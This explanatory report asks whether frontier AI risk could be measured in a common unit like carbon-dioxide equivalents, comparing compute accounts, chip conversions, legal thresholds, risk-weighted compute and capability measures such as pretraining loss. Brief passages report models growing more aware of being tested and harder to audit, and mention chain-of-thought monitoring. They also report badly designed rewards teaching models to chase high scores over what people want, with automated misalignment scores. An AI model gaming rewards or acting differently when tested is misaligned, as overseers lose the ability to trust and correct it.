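The number of training runs falls by 45% in both cases. The risk falls with it in the first case but barely changes in the second. In the first, small independent probabilities add up almost exactly, like tonnes. Risk can therefore be close to additive, but a training run doesn't carry a fixed amount of it.

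The first row also supports a reply to the thought experiment. If nobody knows which developer will cause a disaster, every developer that stops or slows down removes one chance of it. Restraint may also reduce racing. Finke describes companies that say they want to slow down and spend more on safety but fear that others would overtake them. If restraint by ten countries made the eleventh careful enough to lower its risk from 5% to 4%, the total would fall by 25% instead of 8%.

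The effect could also go the other way. If chips and researchers moved to the eleventh country and raised its risk from 5% to 5.5%, the whole gain would disappear. Climate policy has a milder version of this problem, since cuts in some countries can make fuel cheaper for the rest. In AI, the change could happen quickly. Finke considers a country outside a treaty that acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories, and notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far was built in about four months.

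AI Impacts (2016) sorts global public goods by whose effort they require. Defence against asteroids needs only one capable country. Nuclear non-proliferation needs restraint from many countries, each of which may have a reason not to comply. Cutting emissions depends on the combined effort of all countries. Frontier AI risk resembles non-proliferation if one reckless developer can cause a global disaster, and emissions if the danger is spread over many developers. A simple sum of national contributions suits only the second case, and nobody can yet say with confidence which case applies.

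### Factors that hold still

Methane's 100-year factor is uncertain and has changed between IPCC reports, but it rests on physical properties that scientists can measure, and these don't change when farmers introduce a new breed of cattle.

AI has no equivalent of these physical properties. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a fixed compute cap, because developers find better training data and algorithms. The same amount of compute would then produce a more capable and possibly more dangerous system each year. Better safeguards could lower the risk per unit of compute. A factor for converting compute into risk would therefore need updating as data, algorithms and safeguards improve.

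Christoph's permits include such a factor, called a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess a developer's safeguards, and a safer developer would need fewer permits for the same compute. With a multiplier of 0.8, a run of 100 units would need 80 permits, and with 1.5 it would need 150. The idea is sensible, but Christoph doesn't explain how evaluators would turn test results into a multiplier. Most of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is would therefore become disagreement about what the multiplier should be.

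That disagreement is wide, and some AI risks have much less scientific consensus behind them than climate change does. The literature review *International AI Institutions* reports one scholar's argument that AI may not be ready for a body like the IPCC, which was created after almost two decades of international scientific assessments.

Uncertainty of this kind can weaken cooperation as well as measurement. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments with climate games, in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they don't know where the danger threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate, because each doubts that the others will contribute enough and contributing alone seems pointless. Mengesha sees the same weakness in frontier AI safety, where developers and governments disagree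 about how much risk is too much. A common unit would measure each country's contribution but would not establish how much was enough.

### Counting and checking

Emissions inventories are estimates, but outsiders can check them against other statistics and satellite measurements.

In AI, inputs are the easiest part to count. Christoph notes that cloud companies already record chip use by the hour for billing. Harm is much harder to count. According to the World Internet Conference, documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but Finke cites another database that lists only 370 for 2025. The years differ, but a gap of more than twentyfold must come mainly from what each database counts as an incident.

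Even with a reliable count of incidents, regulators would need a measure of exposure to calculate a rate. For self-driving cars, they can calculate crashes per million miles. Tech Policy Press's *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* observes that most other uses of AI have no agreed measure of exposure. If reports of deepfakes double, abuse may have doubled, or people may be using AI more or detecting deepfakes better. No AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, so for the worst risks there are no incidents to count.

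Finke's treaty involves a similar trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. Finke rates possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap on both qualities, and none scores high on both. Everyone can agree on whether a fixed deadline has passed, but a deadline shows little about risk. Progress in safety research and society's defences would show much more, but governments could argue for years about whether there had been enough.

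### When the number improves but the outcome does not

A falling CO2e total usually means less warming than there would otherwise have been. The exceptions mostly come from changes in accounting, such as New York's.

Units for AI would be easier to game. Developers have a lot of money at stake, and Finke expects them to work hard to satisfy whatever condition a treaty sets, whether or not that serves the condition's purpose. A company could split one training run into several to stay below a compute threshold. A government rewarded for the number of safety tests it runs could choose easy ones. If a treaty relaxed its limits after a year without incidents, companies would have a reason to hide incidents. Finke adds that someone who wanted to keep the limits might cause incidents on purpose.

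Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety work also makes AI more capable. A country that doubled its spending on such work in good faith would report a larger contribution, even though it might have increased the risk.

### The case for adopting a faulty unit

Frontier AI risk falls short on every condition, but the climate unit was also imperfect when governments adopted it. They made 100-year factors binding in 1997, seven years after the IPCC published its first, tentative values. Countries could then report comparable totals while scientists kept correcting the factors.

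Christoph makes a similar argument about carbon markets. The EU gave out too many permits at first and the price crashed, but regulators tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. Other policies contributed to that fall, so it doesn't show how much the market achieved on its own, but regulators did have a cap they could tighten. Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm" but thinks an imperfect price on compute would be better than none.

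Two differences weaken the comparison. Errors in CO2e are mostly about size, since cutting methane reduces warming whether a tonne counts as 21 or 84 tonnes of CO2. A wrong unit for AI could reward a country for raising the risk, for example by closing a careful developer whose staff and chips then go to a reckless one. There may also be less time to correct mistakes in an AI unit. Countries took until the 2020s to settle on one methane value for all UN reporting, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that AI develops faster than climate change and brings more immediate competition.

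These objections apply mainly to a unit that countries use for targets or trade. A government that only reports a number has less reason to distort it, and others can ignore the number if it turns out to mean little. The Paris climate rules require countries to report each gas in tonnes alongside the CO2e total, so the data for each gas remain usable even if a conversion factor is wrong. Countries could report on AI the same way, listing compute, test results and incidents separately, and give no total until someone can defend a way of adding them.

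Nine governments and nine companies took a first step in this direction in Paris in November 2026. They signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their AI evaluations in a standard format so that people can compare them. Sierra Leone, which has no frontier developer, signed alongside France and the UK. The declaration contains no numerical targets, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

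A common unit wouldn't fix that by itself. Countries have had one for decades, but Finke notes that only 57 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had submitted their climate pledges by September 2025, though the pledges were due in February.

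## Computing power as a unit

Compute is the closest thing in AI to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and few companies can make them. The chips run in large buildings that inspectors can find and assign to a country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", where "excludable" means that suppliers can withhold it.

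Analysts already compare AI data centres by capacity, much as they would power stations. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Compute is an input, like the tonnes of coal burned that an emissions inventory records as activity data. There is no agreed factor for converting a unit of compute into an amount of risk.

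### Three quantities called compute

"Compute" can mean the work that goes into one model, the chips a country has, or the time those chips spend on each purpose:

| Quantity | Unit | Climate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations (FLOP) used to train one model | Fuel burned by one power station |
| Installed capacity | H100-equivalents | Capacity of a country's power stations |
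| Chip use by purpose | H100-equivalent hours | Emissions by sector |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives its total processing performance, a measure from US export rules, as about 15,800. This is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can therefore do about 1,975 trillion operations per second. If it manages 30% of that in practice, it does this much work in an hour:

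1,975 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 3,600 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations

A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 47 million H100-hours. A country with 100,000 H100s could finish it in 20 days, and one with 10,000 would need about six months. The first country could do 18 such runs a year, or none if it used all its chips to serve customers.

A limit on training compute restricts the size of each model but not the number of models. Limiting installed chips instead would restrict everything a country does with AI, including work that nobody considers dangerous. Checking whether a country has moved its chips from building stronger models to other work requires figures for chip use by purpose.

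All three quantities need rules about what to include. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes a disagreement over whether training compute should cover only the first stage of training, or also later training and running the finished model. For chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute developers use from the compute they own, because a company can rent chips from another.

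### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Chips differ in speed, so counting them is a little like adding tonnes of methane to tonnes of CO2. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* converts each chip to H100 equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100.

The factors follow from published totals. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts Nvidia's sales of the older A100 in the third quarter of 2022 at 215,200 chips, or 67,855 H100-equivalents, which is 0.315 per chip. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 per chip. A country with 100,000 of each type has:

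(100,000 × 0.315) + (100,000 × 1) + (100,000 × 2.5) = 381,500 H100-equivalents

Broadcom's shipments grew by about 65% from the previous quarter when counted in chips, but doubled in H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were faster.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total of AI chips sold in recent years at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. This is an estimate, since most chipmakers don't disclose exact sales. For A100s, the range runs from 23% below the central figure to 30% above it, similar to the margin for global methane emissions.

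The conversion uses one number, peak arithmetic speed, and leaves out several things that affect what a chip can do:

- **Memory.** To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read much of the model from memory. If the memory is slow, the arithmetic units wait.
- **Networking.** Frontier models run on many chips at once, and these must keep exchanging results. A group with slow connections does less work than its H100-equivalents suggest.
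- **Number format.** Some newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster. The 8-bit measure gives them no credit for this.

In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for comparing hardware that runs finished models, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. One chip can therefore have one conversion factor for training and another for running models, much as methane has one for 20 years and another for 100. Choosing a factor is easier for chips than for methane, because engineers can time the chips on the job they will do.

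### Compute thresholds in law

Laws use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later training as well as the first stage.

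These thresholds work as a first filter. A model just above a threshold and one at ten times the threshold fall under the same rules, so the law doesn't convert operations into an amount of risk. Nobody adds up the operations by country either.

The United States came closer to national amounts in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of AI chips. Close allies faced no limit, and sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed largely blocked. Most other countries each got an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance until the end of 2027:

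790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It objected to the burden on American companies and to the damage to relations with countries outside the top tier.

The rule showed that a government can write national compute quotas into law using a single conversion for all chips. But a seller imposed these quotas on its buyers, and the country with the most compute had no quota. A climate pledge is nearly the reverse, since each country limits itself.

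### Compute thresholds in draft treaties

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would require audits above a compute threshold. The audits would cover developers' models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee them and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

The same review collects thresholds from other proposals, which range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Methane's weight, by comparison, varies by a factor of about 20 across the common metrics. The thresholds differ partly because some proposals would require an audit above them and others would impose a ban. The rest of the spread reflects how little anyone knows about the scale at which models become dangerous.

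Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, admit this uncertainty and set their limits low because of it. Superintelligence here means AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, has three levels:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
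| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Developers had already trained models above the upper limit when the proposal appeared. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the proposal, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. They would also ban some research into better algorithms, because such research lets developers do more with the same number of operations. Compliance with this ban would be the hardest part of the plan to measure, because a few people can do research almost anywhere, whereas the chips would be in known buildings. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect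 banned research. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Accounts of what the chips are for

Thresholds on training runs also miss the experiments that precede those runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if governments only delay large runs, developers will keep improving their software and then make a sudden leap when a run is allowed. Lifland wants companies to publish audited accounts of all their compute as a step towards pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

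Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out how to compile such accounts. The procedure resembles an emissions inventory:

| Step | Compute account | Emissions inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | A record of each job, with its chip type and hours | Fuel sales, livestock numbers |
| Aggregation | Conversion into H100-equivalent hours | Conversion into CO2e |
| Classification | Capabilities work or other work | Energy, industry, land and waste |
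| Disclosure | For example, every two weeks | Every two years |
| Audit | Independent auditor | Team of international experts |

The company would log who ran each job, on which chips and for how long, and details such as the model and data used. AI classifiers and human reviewers would decide whether the job helped make models more capable. The company would also estimate how many of its chips were idle. Its public report would include the conversion factors, the estimated error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not helping to make models more capable.

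Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities work:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

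Capabilities work falls from 66% of the total to 20%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. They think a year would probably not be enough and should be used to prepare stronger rules.

A percentage cap has the same weakness as India's climate pledge to limit emissions per unit of GDP. The permitted amount grows with the total. If the invented company had 3.3 times as many chips, 20% of them would do as much capabilities work as 66% did before. For a common unit, governments would need to measure H100-equivalent hours as well as shares. Lifland makes the related point that auditors have to verify a company's whole stock of chips as well as how it divides them.

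Accounts of computing use would in some respects be better than an emissions inventory, because a company can log every job on its chips, while countries have to estimate the methane from their cattle. Classifying the jobs would be harder. A tonne of methane can be counted without knowing why it was emitted, but computing would have to be sorted by purpose, and the same hour of it can serve safety research and make a model more capable.

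Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition for this purpose. They set three conditions:

- Cutting compute for capabilities activities should slow AI progress substantially.
- This should hold even if companies change or relabel their work to avoid the category.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job.

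Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition, so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety research and to serve customers. They think outside access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI.

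This makes sense for a cap, where missing something is the more serious mistake. It works less well for measuring contributions, because a country that funded useful safety research would get no credit for it if the research also had some effect on capabilities.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This looks risky because a good idea may need few chips, but many improvements help only in large training runs, so developers need a lot of compute to test them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

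Dean and Larsen argue that auditors could limit the error in the accounts to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead them. They consider the basic procedure too weak for this, so auditors would need additional checks. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities work might be using 21%. The margin is smaller than the ±8% for global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels, but it is an estimate for a system that doesn't exist yet, while the ±8% is based on decades of practice.

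Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside. These accounts are organized by company, so governments would still have to agree on which country counts the compute.

### How a fixed limit loses value

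Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The framework in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, puts the gain at roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations in two years' time will produce what would take this many today:

10²⁶ × 6 × 6 = 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations

A government could keep a cap of 10²⁶ operations in force, check compliance perfectly and still eventually allow models that would take 36 times that much computing power to train today.

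Companies' own figures show that this has already weakened the thresholds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December post by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) quotes the post as saying that many used "considerably less", and adds that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes later training. A reply points out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more.

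IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models. The company has therefore recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June, although it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. At a sixfold yearly gain, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

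The obvious remedy is to lower the limit every year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites proposals to review thresholds annually or even every couple of months. With a sixfold gain, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. But governments would have to agree on the rate, and estimates differ widely:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | What 10²⁶ operations are worth after two years |
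|---|---|---|
| 3× | Older estimate, first stage of training only | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 16× | Catch-up, median | 2.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average | 3.6 × 10²⁹ |

The two catch-up figures come from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. For a given test score, it finds the least compute any developer had used to reach that score and measures how fast this minimum fell. The rate of decline for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. The overall forecast for the following year is 20 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

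Critics replied that developers may have trained newer models to do well on the tests, and that some models need less compute for training but more each time they answer. Catching up may also be easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a stronger one. These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 60, but one of the critics agreed that 3 is too low for developers who are catching up.

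The rate that matters depends on the danger. For loss of control over the most advanced systems, it is the rate at the frontier. For misuse, the rate of catch-up matters more, because it determines how soon a small group could train a model that only a large company can train today. BackslashN calls Anthropic's figures bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, since smaller, unmonitored groups of chips may soon be enough.

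If a new method helps large runs more than small ones, as in Davidson's example, no single yearly rate can be right for both, and a limit adjusted for large developers will be wrong for small ones.

Climate negotiators have had a much easier task, because methane's 100-year factor rose by only a third in 18 years. Compute still matters a great deal, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Accounts of compute by purpose capture some of what a training threshold misses, because they include the experiments through which developers find efficiency gains. But an hour on an H100 also achieves more each year, so a fixed number of hours is not a stable measure either.

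### Weighting compute by risk

If compute is activity data without an emission factor, one could try to supply the factor. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) for systems that AI companies use internally:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective training compute of a model. *A* is its autonomy, from 0 for a system that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect if it went wrong, relative to the most widely deployed model. Some invented cases show how it works:

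| System | *C* | *A* | *R* | ECAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant with few permissions | 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Research agent that works alone for days | 10²⁶ | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| The same agent, cut off from other systems | 10²⁶ | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

Training the agent took twice as much compute as training the assistant, but the agent's ECAR is more than three times as high. Isolating the agent cuts its ECAR by 93%. Mehta sets a minimum for *R* so that a powerful model never counts as harmless just because it is isolated, since somebody could connect it later.

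This approach is modeled on the international Basel rules, under which banks weight each asset by its risk and must hold more capital against riskier ones. Similarly, a company with a high ECAR would have to isolate its systems more strictly, give them fewer tools and pay for more audits.

ECAR is closer to CO2e than a plain count of operations is, because a safeguard can lower it even when the compute stays the same. But its factors are far less certain than those for gases. If one evaluator gave the research agent 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach, and another gave it 0.9 and 0.4, the second result would be 3.6 times the first. *C* is also uncertain, because "effective" compute is presumably adjusted for better algorithms, and estimates of that adjustment differ even more.

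The scales also shift as the most advanced systems improve. If a competitor built an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, *A* for the older agent would fall by half, and so would its ECAR, even though that agent had not changed. If every system became twice as autonomous, no score would change. Mehta sees the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps the strictest rules on the most advanced systems. But it is a serious fault in a total that countries compare over decades, because the total could stay level while the danger grew.

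Mehta proposes that a national body in each jurisdiction coordinate the scoring. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export control bureau would receive the reports, and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would do the technical evaluation. The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute would coordinate scoring in their jurisdictions, and reports would follow a shared format. This system does not exist yet, and neither American body has the power to demand such reports, so Mehta proposes a voluntary trial.

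That arrangement may work for supervising companies, but with national contributions, a government that wanted its country to look safe would have a reason to score its own developers generously. Under the climate treaties, countries count their own tonnes but take the conversion factors from the IPCC. An international panel could set the AI factors in the same way, though it would have far more work. The IPCC publishes a value for each gas every six or seven years, while an ECAR panel would have to set two values for every important model and revise them whenever a company connected the model to something new.

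## Model capability as a unit

A training run of 10²⁶ operations produces a stronger model every year, so a fixed limit on compute gradually allows more. A limit on what models can do would not loosen in this way, however cheap training became. The climate equivalent is to measure what leaves the chimney instead of the coal that goes in. AI companies and independent testers use three main measures:

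| Measure | What it records | When developers can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | How badly a model predicts unseen text | Before later training |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on many tests, as one score | After training |
| Task time horizon | The length of the tasks a model can complete | After training |

### Pretraining loss

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, which it reads as tokens (words or pieces of words). To measure its loss, developers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this average is what OpenAI calls log-perplexity. If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8,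 its loss would be:

(0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from the same month. These differences look small because loss is logarithmic. A model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and one with a loss of 0.732 about 48%.

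### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and each one stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many of them into one scale, building on the *Rosetta Stone* framework of Ho and colleagues. An online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, names the technique as item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different tests. In its usual form, the expected score on a benchmark is:

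Score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so each model needs to take only some of the tests. On a hypothetical benchmark with *D* = 150 and *a* = 0.1, a model with *C* = 127 would score 9%, one at 149 would score 48%, and one at 171 would score 89%.

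Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Individual scores are less precise than they look. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At Epoch AI's estimated trend of 16.6 points a year, that interval covers five months of progress.

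Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. Its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on that version, compared with 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 186.3 for an unreleased Anthropic model from November. Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, so the gap between the companies may be smaller than these scores suggest.

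Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also top Epoch AI's version. But when Epoch AI gave them and four other models tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Task time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

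Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Each model tries each task about eight times, and human experts do the same tasks against the clock. METR then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. A simple curve of this kind is:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the time a human needs to complete the task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. A model with an 8-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

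Time horizons have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had to add much longer tasks, and it estimates how long these would take a human. It also added open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

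### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for AI developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, progress in prediction should give early warning of new abilities, even ones nobody has thought to test.

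OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on the same code from its own software, which it had kept out of training. A model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit and more aware of being tested.

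Developers would therefore agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in full.

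The window may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. From 0.732 in November 2026, the loss would fall to 0.70 in two and a half months at the new rate and to 0.68 in four months. At the old rate, it would reach 0.70 in 2028 and 0.68 in 2029.

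METR also warns against reading the loss figures as a measure of overall progress. 机器之心 reports that METR puts the speed-up in loss at 4 to 10 times but found no similar jump in the ECI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The test set also consists of code, and developers have trained recent models on more code, which could lower their loss without making them better in general. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured other companies' models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and got similar results on all three. This weakens the objection about code, but the small size of OpenAI's test set remains a problem.

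### Why losses from two labs cannot be compared

Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two labs test equally good models on the same passage of 1,000 characters. Each model's negative logarithms add up to 200 over the whole passage. Lab A's system splits the passage into 250 tokens and Lab B's into 400:

| | Total | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per character |
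|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 200 | 250 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Lab B | 200 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Under a common limit of 0.70 per token, Lab B would have to stop and Lab A could continue, even though their models predict the text equally well. Davidmanheim points out that this problem affects real companies, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A simple per-token comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any limit.

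Measuring loss per character removes this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment isn't hard. But the labs also use different test texts. Code is more repetitive than prose, so the same model might have a loss of 0.20 per character on a novel and 0.10 on a program. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.225 for its latest internal one, and OpenAI's run from 0.99 to 0.732. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

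A shared test set would solve most of this, and national inventories solve a similar problem by using common IPCC methods. The test set would have to stay secret, because a developer could train on any text it knew would be in it.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December 2026. Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it scored. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index:

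| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. All three have a loss of about 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that a low loss sets a minimum for what a model can do but no maximum.

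Loss is also easy to make worse on purpose. A developer could change how training ends, or train for a slightly different goal than predicting the next token, and still have a strong model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. The developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results to lower its score on a capability index.

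Kaplan's most important objection concerns safety. If developers couldn't improve pretraining, they would probably give smaller pretrained models much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of sets of practice tasks, and a badly designed reward in one set can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan links some recent misbehaviour by models to such faults.

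As evidence, Kaplan gives the results of an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Four Claude models went through later training at about the same time:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

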